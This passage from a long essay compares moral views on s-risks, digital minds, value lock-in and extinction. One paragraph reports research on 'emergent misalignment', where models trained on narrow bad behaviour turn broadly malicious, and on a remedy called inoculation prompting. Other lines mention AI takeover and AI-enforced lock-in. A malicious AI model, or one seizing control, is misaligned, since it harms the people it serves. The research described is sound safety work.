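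The methods could also encourage recklessness, because an agent that expects a harmless fallback may demand more. DiGiovanni therefore looks for conditions under which using them gives neither side a reason to raise its demands. He expects advanced AI systems to use such methods by default, so the research matters mainly if early decisions would rule them out. Developers might, for instance, forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed all humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached, though developers may reasonably hesitate to let an AI rewrite its goals unchecked.

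### Cruel people and malicious AI

Cruel people in power make many disasters more likely, including totalitarian rule and wars between great powers. *Risks from malevolent actors* therefore treats malevolence as a risk factor rather than a separate kind of risk. According to *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, fanatical ideologies can have similar effects, because their followers may think wrongdoers deserve extreme suffering.

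Proposed remedies include better research on malevolence, political safeguards that keep malevolent people from rising to power and, more controversially, genetic selection against traits such as sadism and psychopathy. The Center for Reducing Suffering expects work on malevolent traits to be more widely accepted than general attempts to make people more moral, and to do more to reduce s-risks in particular.

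AI systems can develop similar traits. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes research on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behavior often becomes malicious in general. The Center's researchers found that this can happen even when the examples contain no bad behavior. They also worked on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions ask for the bad behavior so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. In unpublished work, they are testing whether training on zero-sum games makes a model spiteful.

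Keeping cruel agents from power makes futures that are bad on almost any view less likely. It also has clear value for presentists, because a tyranny could begin within the lifetimes of people now alive. The methods are easier to object to than the aim. For example, whoever decided which candidates had failed a test for malevolence could use it against their opponents.

### Protecting digital minds

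Digital minds may suffer even if nobody wants them to. The Center for Reducing Suffering has recently published essays on AI welfare and on basic rights for AI systems. It acknowledges that many people who agree such systems deserve some concern think that giving rights to current ones goes too far.

A rule that requires developers to give conscious digital workers decent lives improves the workers' lives without preventing their existence, as in the first column of the table. A ban on creating conscious software prevents all of these workers from existing. If they would have had good lives with occasional distress, the ban is bad on the total view and good on the absolute negative view. A critical-level view also favors the ban if their lives would have fallen below the critical level.

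Developers might instead build workers that do the same jobs without being able to suffer. Anthis notes that this depends on how useful suffering is for the work. If these workers feel nothing at all, then on the total view it is good to replace miserable minds with them but bad to replace happy ones.

For presentists, rules for future minds have almost no value. But if any AI system running today is conscious, its welfare counts as much as anyone else's on their view.

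### Widening moral concern

Anthis calls threats to how well future lives go "quality risks." One way to reduce them is for people to care about the welfare of more beings. This matters most for the small, powerless minds that may make up much of the future population.

If those minds will exist regardless of whether people care about them, concern for them improves their lives, which is good on nearly every view. But people who care about digital minds may also create more of them. Suppose an indifferent civilisation would create 100 minds, each with a welfare of −5. A concerned civilisation would create 1,000, of which 990 have a welfare of 10 and the other ten have a welfare of −60 because of mistakes. Wider concern then adds 9,900 units of happiness and raises suffering from 500 units to 600. This change is good on the total view and bad on the absolute negative view. On a weak negative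 view, it is good if suffering counts less than 99 times as much as happiness. On a critical-level view, it is good if the critical level is below about 10.9.

Wider concern for digital minds could also invite the kind of extortion that Anthis describes, because nobody gains by threatening to torture them unless someone powerful cares about them. Surrogate goals and commitments never to give in would reduce this danger. There is also better evidence that concern prevents suffering than that it invites extortion. Factory farming shows that indifference can cause suffering on an enormous scale, whereas nobody has yet tortured software to extort a rival. Extortion could still matter more than indifference if it led to much more intense suffering.

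Spreading concern for digital minds today might also have no lasting effect. If misaligned AI takes control, human attitudes to digital minds will no longer matter much, unless the AI has learned those attitudes.

### Spreading suffering-focused ethics

The Center for Reducing Suffering also tries to persuade people that suffering deserves special priority. It runs an online course on suffering-focused ethics and wants people who are privately concerned about suffering to know that others are too. It advises staying out of party politics, because a cause that becomes part of a culture war provokes a backlash and loses potential allies.

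Unlike the other kinds of s-risk work, this kind changes what people want to do about a large future as well as how carefully they do it. Some people it persuades might work to help the miserable 1%, while others might oppose space settlement altogether. Given the values in the table, a total utilitarian should conclude that a campaign that makes it one percentage point more likely that the future never happens does more harm than good unless it also makes it nearly 16 points more likely that the miserable person gets a good life.

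People who weigh happiness and suffering more equally therefore have reason to oppose such campaigns, even if they support research on s-risks. One participant in an online debate called wider adoption of suffering-focused views relatively bad for people with more conventional values, and hoped that there would be less incentive to spread suffering-focused views if everyone did some s-risk work. The two sides may also disagree about timing, since people who already prioritize suffering have reason to ask others to take a position now, while those who hope for a vast and happy future may prefer that humanity reflect longer first.

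Knutsson raises the opposite worry, that some philosophical ideas may make s-risks more likely. Possible examples he gives include the belief that adding happy lives is important even if this means more extreme suffering, and the belief that humanity has a cosmic purpose to settle the universe. He adds that this is no reason to silence such ideas.

### How likely are s-risks?

The answer depends heavily on the definition of astronomical suffering. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, says in *‘S-risks’* that the future will very likely contain at least some suffering, possibly far more than Earth has ever seen. But it guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself.

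That second estimate partly reflects the values of whoever makes it. Gloor's future is far better than extinction on the total view but worse on the absolute negative view. A negative utilitarian could accept all of 80,000 Hours' forecasts and still conclude that outcomes worse than extinction are quite likely.

DiGiovanni agrees that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. In the forum discussion *How likely are s-risks*, one participant rated them much less likely than extinction or successful alignment. Max Daniel argued in a 2017 talk that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. None of these judgments comes from a quantitative model. Optimists can cite Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument about what powerful agents will want, and the worst futures also require very specific failures.

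The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that the probability of astronomical suffering (an "s-risk") is too high to ignore, though nobody can calculate it precisely. Cruelty, indifference and natural processes have caused mass suffering before, and new technology and larger populations could increase its scale. There are also many routes to an s-risk. If ten independent routes each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 9.6%. However, the routes may not be independent. If all ten required large-scale space settlement, and settlement had a 2% chance, the combined risk could not exceed 2%.

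On suffering-focused views, even a very low probability of astronomical suffering may be enough to justify work to prevent it. Suppose an astronomically bad future would contain a million times as much suffering as one in which life on Earth continues as it is now. If the bad future has a 0.001% chance and the ordinary one a 10% chance, cutting the first risk by a tenth prevents ten times as much expected suffering as turning the ordinary future into a paradise. This resembles "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises an enormous reward in return for your wallet, and the size of the reward seems to outweigh your doubts. The Center replies that s-risks are too probable to dismiss in the same way.

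On the total view, the probability matters much more. The participant who worried about spreading suffering-focused views guessed that s-risks are about 100 times less likely than other existential risks, and that the available work on them is perhaps a tenth as effective. By those guesses, work to prevent extinction is about 1,000 times as valuable as work on s-risks if the worst futures are as bad as the best are good and survival would lead to one of the best. If survival would achieve only a tenth of the best feasible value, as in MacAskill's illustration, the ratio falls to about 100.

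Those guesses compare typical projects, and the first few projects in a new field can be unusually valuable. When 80,000 Hours published its estimate in 2022, it thought fewer than 50 people worldwide worked explicitly on s-risks. In December 2026 the Center for Reducing Suffering had about three full-time staff and was trying to raise $100,000 to hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance.

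## Is preventing the lock-in of values good on every view?

Many rulers have wanted their values to last forever. They failed because they died, their successors disagreed with them, or rivals and rebels overthrew them. Advanced AI could remove all of these obstacles. On any moral view, what it is worth to prevent that depends on a comparison:

value of preventing lock-in = expected value of the futures an open process would reach − value of the future under the locked-in values.

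An open process lets people change course, but it may not end well. Whether preventing lock-in is good or bad therefore depends on which values would otherwise become permanent and on what people would do with their freedom.

### How AI could make values permanent

MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) is a series of essays from Forethought, two of them written with Fin Moorhouse, about improving the futures in which humanity survives. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, lists the ways the series says values could be locked in. A ruler could build a set of values into AI systems that run a government and nobody can overthrow. Digital minds could keep the same values for millions of years, and medicine might let human rulers live indefinitely. A dictatorship could design its citizens to be loyal, and people could alter their own minds so that they never doubted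 a belief. Even without a dictator, countries could sign treaties that AI systems would enforce forever.

Outside shocks would become rarer too. Technology would stop upsetting the social order once there was little left to invent, and a single world power would have no competitors. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them.

In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, MacAskill said lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. Neither offered a model, and Mogensen pointed out that the answer depends on what counts as lock-in.

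MacAskill's proposals for keeping the future open include spreading control of AI widely, stopping autocrats from using it to entrench themselves, delaying claims to resources in space, and giving treaties expiry dates. A country could also slow AI development at the most dangerous stage if it had a large lead or an agreement with its competitors. MacAskill calls the aim "viatopia", a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future without having decided in advance what that would be.

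### Why a near-best future may be hard to reach

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of prosperous futures come close to the best possible. If almost all of them did, it would hardly matter whose values became permanent. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half that value. A future has half the value if it is exactly as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction.

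They then describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, with no war and very little suffering. It could still lose most of its potential value through a mistake that nobody living in it would notice. It might treat digital minds as property, for example, or ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural.

Some of the clearest cases come from population ethics. The total view may favor vast numbers of modest lives where a critical-level view favors fewer excellent ones, so a regime that locked in either view could cause a catastrophe by the standards of the other.

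A simple model suggests how much such mistakes could reduce the value of the future. In the model, that value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures are at least half as good as that. The model probably exaggerates the difficulty of reaching a good future by treating the factors as independent, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well is also more likely to get other moral questions right.

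### Which moral views are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if a mostly great future is very unlikely by its standards (say, below 1%) unless people deliberately aim for the best outcome. The total view is fussy because it holds that value grows in proportion to the resources used well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible. A mostly great future would also have to use resources in almost exactly the right ways, because the best uses probably create far more value than typical ones.

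Some people respond by putting an upper bound on value, and MacAskill sees the appeal. If value is proportional to size, a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times as large as a common-sense utopia, with extinction otherwise, has twice the expected value of a common-sense utopia for certain. He finds it problematic to choose the gamble.

Most bounded views turn out to be fussy too, for reasons that depend on what the bound applies to:

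- **The whole universe.** If the universe contains vast numbers of aliens, humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over so small a range a curve is almost a straight line, so the view behaves as if it had no bound.
- **Humanity's contribution, with good and bad things bounded separately.** Suppose one star system of good things gets us halfway to the upper bound, and one of bad things gets us halfway to an equal lower bound. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars that devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things then loses half of all achievable value.
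- **Humanity's contribution, with bad things subtracted from good ones before the bound applies.** This view is easygoing, but it has strange results. If a million galaxies of bad things are exactly cancelled by good ones, adding a single utopia around one star turns a future no better than extinction into a near-best one.

The last view may also favor extinction if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, because a small chance of an enormous dystopia would then outweigh a large chance of utopia.

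This survey covers only views that can compare every pair of prospects and put numbers on them, which excludes many person-affecting views. Some of those are probably easygoing. Lukas Gloor said in the symposium that a common-sense utopia sounds appealing partly because it gives existing people continuity, and many of them have goals that need few resources.

Fussiness matters for lock-in because it determines how much value would be lost by locking in a decent but unambitious regime. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, a common-sense utopia has 0.01% of the best feasible value on an unbounded view and 80% on a bounded one. If the alternative to locking in this utopia is a gamble between the best future and extinction, the gamble is better on the unbounded view when its chance of success is above 0.01%, but on the bounded view only when that chance is above 80%.

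### Would reflection and trade find the best future?

People with very different values agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this agreement will last, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Once people can use technology to optimise for the purposes themselves, a life designed for maximum pleasure may look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many desires as possible. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their values may move further apart as they do more.

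Superintelligent advisers could correct factual and logical errors, but people would start from different values and might ignore advice they disliked. Objective moral truths, if they exist, may be too strange to motivate anyone, and without them we have little reason to expect everyone to converge on the same values. Great wealth may not make people altruistic, since billionaires give away only about 6% of what their fortunes could earn each year.

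Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. Someone who wants Earth to remain wild could give up distant galaxies to someone who wants to fill them with happy minds, and both would get most of what they care about. A few people with the right values might then be enough for a good future. But a world that allows trade may also allow people to extort others by threatening to create suffering. Trade also fails if power is so concentrated that nobody with the right values has anything to offer. And an open society could lose control of its future to what Brobin calls "evolutionary forces", in which case the groups that expand fastest would end up controlling everything, whatever anyone had concluded on reflection.

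In 2022, MacAskill thought that a surviving civilisation could expect to achieve less than 1% of the best feasible value. These arguments raised that estimate to between 5% and 10%. This is still a low forecast for openness, but the doubts about convergence strengthen the case against concentrated power. If everyone who reflected reached the same correct view, even a dictator might eventually do what was best. A surprising number of early readers believed this. But if people's conclusions differ, it matters that many of them keep a share of the resources.

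### Survival and flourishing

Let S be the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future this century, and F the share of the best feasible value we can expect if we do. The gain from perfecting the future, divided by the gain from guaranteeing survival, is

S × (1 − F) / ((1 − S) × F).

MacAskill's figures of 80% for S and 10% for F give the ratio of 36 reported earlier. The ratio is 361 if S is 95% and F is 5%, and 9,801 if S is 99% and F is 1%. With MacAskill's figures, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all risk to survival. MacAskill adds that a world that only just avoids extinction is likely to be badly run, so the futures that survival work makes possible are probably worse than average.

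These ratios compare complete solutions to each problem, and nobody can achieve either. MacAskill considers the difficulty of making progress on F the strongest objection to the approach, and claims only that the two kinds of work have similar priority.

The essays also mostly set aside futures that are worse than extinction. In unpublished work that allows for moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. At those weights, preventing extinction would still be good in the earlier three-future example.

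### A cautious policy and an ambitious one

Moorhouse and MacAskill use three versions of utilitarianism to show how much the treatment of moral uncertainty matters. For each version, they assign extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1.

| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
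| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

A cautious policy has a 90% chance of leading to common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious policy has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. If we give the three views equal credence and average the table's values, the cautious policy scores about 0.5 and the ambitious one about −333. Almost all of the difference comes from the table's value of −10,000 for the worst future.

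However, the first and third views both count bad things in proportion to their amount, so we could assume that they agree on how bad the worst future is. We then multiply the unbounded view's values by 10,000, and the cautious policy scores about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider giving each view's values the same statistical spread, which makes the cautious policy look only slightly better than the ambitious one.

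Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first scale because it implies that discovering a larger universe should reduce the influence of unbounded views on familiar choices. In the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought, which on this scale should have cut that influence to less than a billionth of what it had been. Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that fussy, unbounded views should have more influence on choices between futures that are all better than extinction. If so, uncertainty about ethics favors keeping the future open over settling for a merely pleasant one.

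### The sign on each view

Whether preventing lock-in is good depends on which regime would be locked in, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an open process has a 50% chance of reaching a future with 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Otherwise it ends in wasteful competition, with 20 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. The table gives the expected effect of replacing each of three possible regimes with this process.

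| Regime prevented | Its happiness and suffering | Change in happiness | Change in suffering | Total view | Absolute negative view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel | 10 and 200 | +500 | −175 | +675 | Good |
| Humane but small | 100 and 1 | +410 | +24 | +386 | Bad |
| Generous | 800 and 5 | −290 | +20 | −310 | Bad |

However we weigh suffering against happiness, preventing the lock-in of the cruel regime is good and preventing the lock-in of the generous one is bad. Preventing the lock-in of the humane but small regime is good only if suffering counts less than about 17 times as much as happiness.

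That result also depends on what happens if values are not locked in. On the total view, preventing the humane regime becomes bad if the chance of avoiding wasteful competition falls below about 12%. Competitors might use up resources in wars or in a race to claim distant stars, and those who stopped to create happy lives would fall behind. A total utilitarian who expects this has a reason to accept a mediocre regime.

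Competition could look even worse on a critical-level view, because it favors cheap, short-lived workers such as Hanson's spurs. A regime that allowed only a small population with excellent lives might then be better than an open future, even if the regime produced far less total happiness. The same could be true on the average view, unless the lives of past animals have made the average so low that adding many modestly good lives would raise it.

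Presentists care about lock-in mainly because it could begin soon. If a global tyranny would destroy a quarter of the remaining welfare of the eight billion people alive today, making it one percentage point less likely is worth as much as saving about 20 million of them. The figure could be much higher if AI let the tyrant and the victims live for centuries. But people alive today gain almost nothing from a long period of reflection whose benefits arrive after they die, and they lose if it delays medical progress.

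For those who accept the procreation asymmetry, a locked-in regime can resemble Thomas's "drab" future, so the case for preventing lock-in is strongest if the regime would contain a lot of misery.

### A minimal guarantee against suffering

People who give priority to suffering might prefer to lock in one rule and leave everything else open. For example, AI systems could permanently enforce a ban on creating minds in extreme agony. Suppose an open process would adopt and keep such a ban in 95% of futures, and abandon it in the rest. On the absolute negative view, an early guarantee is valuable because it would preserve the ban in the other 5%, and any happiness that people might create by keeping their options open has no value.

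On the total view, the guarantee need not sacrifice much value. Very little happiness depends on torture, and the ban would make threats of torture less credible, which would help the trades that Moorhouse and MacAskill hope for. The case for the ban should be especially strong on bounded views that treat good and bad things separately, since on those views a single star system of bad things could spoil a civilisation of 10²² stars.

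It is hard to write a ban on suffering today that will still make sense in a million years. A definition of suffering based on human brains might leave out most digital minds, while a very broad one might forbid ordinary lives that include some pain. Either mistake would last as long as the ban if nobody could amend it, but a ban that people can amend is no longer a guarantee, because they can also repeal it. One compromise would make the ban easy to extend to new kinds of minds but require near-universal agreement to weaken it. An overly broad ban would still be hard to fix under that arrangement.

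A system strong enough to prevent torture in every star system forever could enforce almost anything else, so whoever captured it could impose a much worse lock-in. On suffering-focused views, an early guarantee against torture is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents more suffering than the risk of capture adds.

### Is a rule against lock-in itself a lock-in?

A permanent ban on permanent regimes has a similar problem. It requires an authority that nobody can overthrow, and it imposes one generation's preference for openness on every later one, including generations that might decide, after long reflection, that they had found the right values and wanted to secure them.

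Defenders can answer that the ban excludes far fewer futures than the regimes it prevents would, much as a constitution that guarantees elections settles less than one that names a king for life. That is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, but the ban still isn't neutral, because openness tends to favor people whose values spread through argument, trade or rapid growth over those who want to protect a tradition or keep space empty. In the symposium, the philosopher Tyler John went further and described attempts to change the long-term future as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified.

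Temporary rules avoid the strict form of the objection. Under MacAskill's proposal for explicitly temporary commitments, a treaty on settling space might expire after 30 years unless its members renewed it. But someone could be ready to seize control when it lapsed.

### The Existential Choices debate

The EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, held its *Existential Choices Debate Week* from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users marked on a scale how far they agreed that an extra person or donation would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction than by improving the futures in which "we" survive. Commenters in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) included people at both ends of the scale and near the middle.

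The statement's wording made a large difference. "We" meant all intelligent life originating on Earth, so a future run by AI could count as survival even if every human died. During the week, Tremlett clarified that such a future should count only if the AI systems mattered morally. Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in the original sense at well below 1% this century. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put it at about 90% without a global moratorium, because he expected AI to destroy the biosphere and doubted that the AI left behind would matter morally. Two people with the same population ethics could therefore vote in opposite ways if they disagreed about AI takeover or machine consciousness.

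Several people who preferred to improve the future did so because of their moral views. One negative utilitarian saw no value in survival unless it reduced suffering. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, saw no value in ensuring that future beings exist, but gave priority to their welfare because so many of them might exist anyway. Others thought that factory farming made the present world bad overall and expected this to continue.

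Many on the other side doubted that anyone could improve the distant future on purpose. One challenged supporters to name any work from 20 years ago that was aimed specifically at the future and still mattered. Mogensen put the doubt more precisely, arguing that extinction is permanent, whereas changes in values and institutions may fade unless something soon locks them in. MacAskill replied that some present choices, such as those about the rights of digital minds, could affect a later lock-in. He also recalled that work on AI takeover had once looked just as hopeless.

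MacAskill argued for improving the future mainly because so few people are trying to. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. By contrast, hardly anyone would pay to ensure that distant galaxies are used well. Tremlett doubted that a figure designed for small safety decisions could be scaled up this way. Even if it can, it measures how much people want to survive, and many people also oppose tyranny. The argument from neglect is therefore much stronger for questions such as who should own the stars than for preventing a dictatorship.

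## Can the views be weighed against each other by expected value?

An act's expected moral value is calculated by multiplying its value on each moral view by one's credence in that view, then adding up the results. If this method works, people who are unsure about population ethics can still decide whether to prevent extinction or delay AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill used it to compare a cautious policy with an ambitious one, averaging over three moral views, and the better policy depended on how they scaled the views.

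Weighing the views by expected value treats uncertainty about ethics like any other uncertainty. People insure their homes against fire even though they think one is unlikely, because a fire would cost so much. Similarly, someone who thinks the total view is probably false may still have reason to act on it when the stakes on that view are enormous.

The sum needs a common unit of value, and Greaves and Ord show how much depends on it. Their earlier populations of 4 and 16 people score 200 and 400 on the total view and 50 and 25 on the average view. For someone with equal credence in the two views, the larger population is better by

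½ × (400 − 200) + ½ × (25 − 50) = 87.5.

If the average view's scores are written as 50 million and 25 million instead, the same sum comes to about −12.5 million, and the smaller population is better.

### Setting a common scale

One solution is to look for something that has value under each view. A year of good health for a living person has value under both presentism and the total view, which differ only on whether future people count too. It seems natural to give that year the same value under both. Greaves and Ord call this the content-based approach.

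Setting a common scale for two views by matching their units in a case where they agree can give conflicting results if they agree in more than one case. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for the worse off. In their version of prioritarianism, the value of a life is the square root of its length. Suppose we can save two people who would each live nine more years. If both have lived 16 years so far, each rescue is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism. If both have lived 64 years, each rescue is still worth 9 on utilitarianism but only √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 on prioritarianism. In either case the views agree that the second rescue adds as much value as the first, so either case could set the scale. But one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case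 and about 16.5 in the second.

Structural approaches compare views using only the pattern of their scores. Range normalisation rescales each view's scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on every view. Variance normalisation equalises the variance of the scores instead. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) defend variance normalisation as the most plausible way to give every theory "equal say".

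The result depends on which options we include. Suppose someone has 60% credence in the total view and 40% in the average view. If the two populations above are the only options, normalisation makes the gap between them equally large on both views, so the larger population wins. Adding a third option, 1,000 people at welfare −25, reverses the ranking, even though this option is the worst on both views. Scores on the total view then run from −25,000 to 400, so the gap of 200 between the original populations is only 0.8% of the range. On the average view, the gap of 25 is a third of the range. Variance normalisation gives the same reversal.

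We could avoid this by normalising over every possible option, but we would then have to decide how much weight to give each one. *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future* (Rozendal, 2019) points out that we don't know the range of possible future populations or how to spread probability over it, and that each way of doing so gives a different scale.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a third approach, on which moral views already assign value on a universal scale. Suppose someone who thinks human welfare is ten times as valuable as animal welfare comes to think the two are equally valuable. They might now value animals more than before, or humans less. The two resulting views rank every option in the same way, but much more is at stake on the view that raises the value of animals. This approach treats them as different moral theories and holds that we should divide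 our credence between them using the same intuitions and arguments we use elsewhere in ethics. Greaves and Ord also mention a subjectivist position, on which each person must choose a scale, but no rule determines which one.

### Large populations and the total view

Greaves and Ord use expected moral value to examine a choice about extinction. One act would certainly make the present generation slightly better off but add a small risk that no later generation ever exists. They assume that present people live out their lives either way.

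Suppose someone has 1% credence in the total view and 99% in presentism, and uses the content-based scale. They are considering an act that gives one unit of welfare to each of 8 billion people but raises the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If humanity survives, 10¹⁶ future people will each have a welfare of one. On presentism, the act is worth 8 × 10⁹ units. The total view counts the same benefit but also an expected loss of 10¹³ units. Weighted by credence, presentism contributes about 7.9 × 10⁹ units in favor of the act, and the total view contributes about 10¹¹ against it. The act therefore has negative expected moral value, even though the person is 99% sure that it is good.

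The act would come out as good if there were fewer than about 8 × 10¹⁴ future people. Making presentism's units a thousand times larger also reverses the verdict, but only if the future population is below about 8 × 10¹⁷.

If the views are weighed by expected value, the total view decides the verdict once the future population is large enough, and any larger population gives the same verdict. This holds for any credence in the total view above zero and any scale for comparing the views that doesn't change with population size. The total view's stake is roughly the added risk multiplied by the number of future people and their average welfare, and this product has no upper limit. The other views that Greaves and Ord consider, apart from critical-level views, have only a limited stake whenever they favor the risky act. Presentism and necessitarianism count a fixed number of people. On the average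 view, two outcomes can't differ by more than the gap between the best-off and worst-off lives. On variable-value views, the multiplier applied to average welfare levels off as the population grows.

Real populations may already be large enough for the total view to determine the choice. In Greaves and Ord's earlier example, the present generation gives up 0.1% of its welfare to make extinction slightly less likely. There is 99 times as much at stake on the total view as on a person-affecting view, so the total view determines the choice if one's credence in it is more than about 1% of one's credence in the person-affecting view. This assumes that humanity would last another million years. If it would last only 100,000 years, the ratio falls to nine.

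The ratio is much larger for space settlement. Greaves and Ord imagine people giving up 10% of their quality of life for a century to settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. The total view's stake is then 100 million times the person-affecting view's.

The same reasoning applies to delaying AI. In the earlier example, a ten-year delay reduced the average living person's life expectancy by 97 years and raised humanity's chance of survival by 12 percentage points. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord calculate that even a one-in-ten chance that humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species implies an expected 10 to 20 trillion future people. If survival leads to 10 trillion lives of 80 years each, 1% credence in the total view is just enough to give the delay positive expected value, even with the other 99% in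 presentism.

These results assume a content-based scale. If we normalise over only the two available options, the difference in value between them is the same on both views, so presentism outweighs the total view by 99 to 1 however many people might live in the future. Greaves and Ord report that the total view can still determine the choice on some structural approaches, but only in more complicated circumstances.

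### Negative views have growing stakes too

Greaves and Ord's list contains no negative views. They write that another view could counterbalance the total view only if it favored the risky act more and more strongly, without limit, as the possible future population grows. They doubt that any serious view does so. Their example is the deliberately implausible "Reverse Total View", which assigns each outcome the negative of its value on the total view.

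Rozendal shows that more plausible views meet this condition. On a weak negative view, a future with enough suffering is bad overall, and a future twice as large with the same mix of lives is twice as bad. Rozendal sets stricter views aside because they always favor extinction, but they might not if survivors could relieve suffering elsewhere. Even a view with a predictable verdict can change the overall result when views are weighed together. On the absolute negative view, the stakes grow with population in the same way as on the weak view.

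In the example with 10¹⁶ future people, suppose that each of them will experience 1.1 units of happiness and 0.1 of suffering, and that the present generation's gain consists only of happiness. Credence is now 1% in the total view, 79% in presentism and 20% in the absolute negative view, with a unit of suffering equally bad on all three. On the absolute negative view, the risky act prevents 10¹² units of suffering in expectation. Weighted by credence, this gain is 2 × 10¹¹, twice the weighted loss of 10¹¹ on the total view, so the risky act is good again. If the future population were a thousand times larger, both figures would grow a thousandfold and the act would still be good.

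Population size therefore no longer settles the sign. For someone whose credence is divided only between the total view and the absolute negative view, an intervention that adds both happiness and suffering is good if

credence in the total view > suffering added / happiness added.

The table applies this to four of the invented examples above. The last column shows the credence needed if the absolute negative view's stakes are ten times as large.

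| Intervention | Happiness added | Suffering added | Credence in the total view needed | Credence needed on the larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | 794 | 48 | 6% | 39% |
| Alignment research with a 5% share of near misses | 950 | 41 | 4% | 31% |
| Preventing the lock-in of a humane but small regime | 410 | 24 | 6% | 38% |
| Widening moral concern | 9,900 | 100 | 1% | 9% |

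Someone would have to be very confident in the absolute negative view to oppose any of these interventions on the smaller scale, but on the larger scale people with ordinary credences could disagree about most of them. A less hopeful forecast has a similar effect. If survival added 794 units of happiness and 400 of suffering, someone would need about 50% credence in the total view to favor preventing extinction, even on the smaller scale.

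Weak negative views are harder to put on a common scale with the total view because they have more in common with it. Suppose that suffering counts ten times as much as happiness. A future with between one and ten times as much happiness as suffering is then good on the total view but bad on this weak negative view. Rozendal calls this range the "disagreement zone". One of Rozendal's examples has 10²¹ happy lives and half as many equally unhappy ones. If we call this 100 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, the future is worth +50 on the total view. Its value on the weak negative view depends on what we assume the two views agree about.

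- If they agree about suffering, happiness counts a tenth as much on the weak negative view, and the future is worth 10 − 50 = −40.
- If they agree about happiness, suffering counts ten times as much, and the future is worth 100 − 500 = −400.

With equal credence in the two views, the future's expected moral value is +5 on the first scale and −175 on the second. Suffering effectively gets about 1.8 times the weight of happiness on the first scale and 5.5 times on the second. Rozendal finds the first scale unfair because someone with 50% credence in the total view could never give suffering more than twice the weight of happiness, however extreme the other view was.

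People who can't choose between the scales could divide their credence between them, as the universal-scale approach suggests. The higher-stakes scale then has much more influence. In Rozendal's example, the future is bad overall if the −400 version gets more than about 3% of one's credence in the weak negative view. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, finds it plausible that the higher-stakes scale should usually decide, but is wary of letting it do so when one's credence in it is very small.

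MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord conclude that someone uncertain about how to weigh suffering against happiness should give suffering some extra weight. Some plausible views give suffering more weight than happiness, others weigh the two equally, and they judge that no reasonable view gives suffering less. Their argument doesn't show how much extra weight to give, and whether preventing extinction has positive or negative value depends on the amount.

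Rozendal also considers whether we should stop averaging across views when they disagree enormously, as when a future is a near-utopia on one view and a catastrophe on another. He replies that any cut-off would be arbitrary, and that the urge to set one looks like scope neglect, our tendency to treat all very large numbers alike. If one act is as bad as 10²³ deaths on one view, and the alternative is as bad as 10²⁴ deaths on another, calling this a tie ignores a difference of 9 × 10²³ deaths. This is a good reply if the views share a scale. But the two ways of scaling the weak negative view differ by a factor of ten, so a tenfold difference in stakes may come only from the choice of scale.

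### Critical levels and lexical priority

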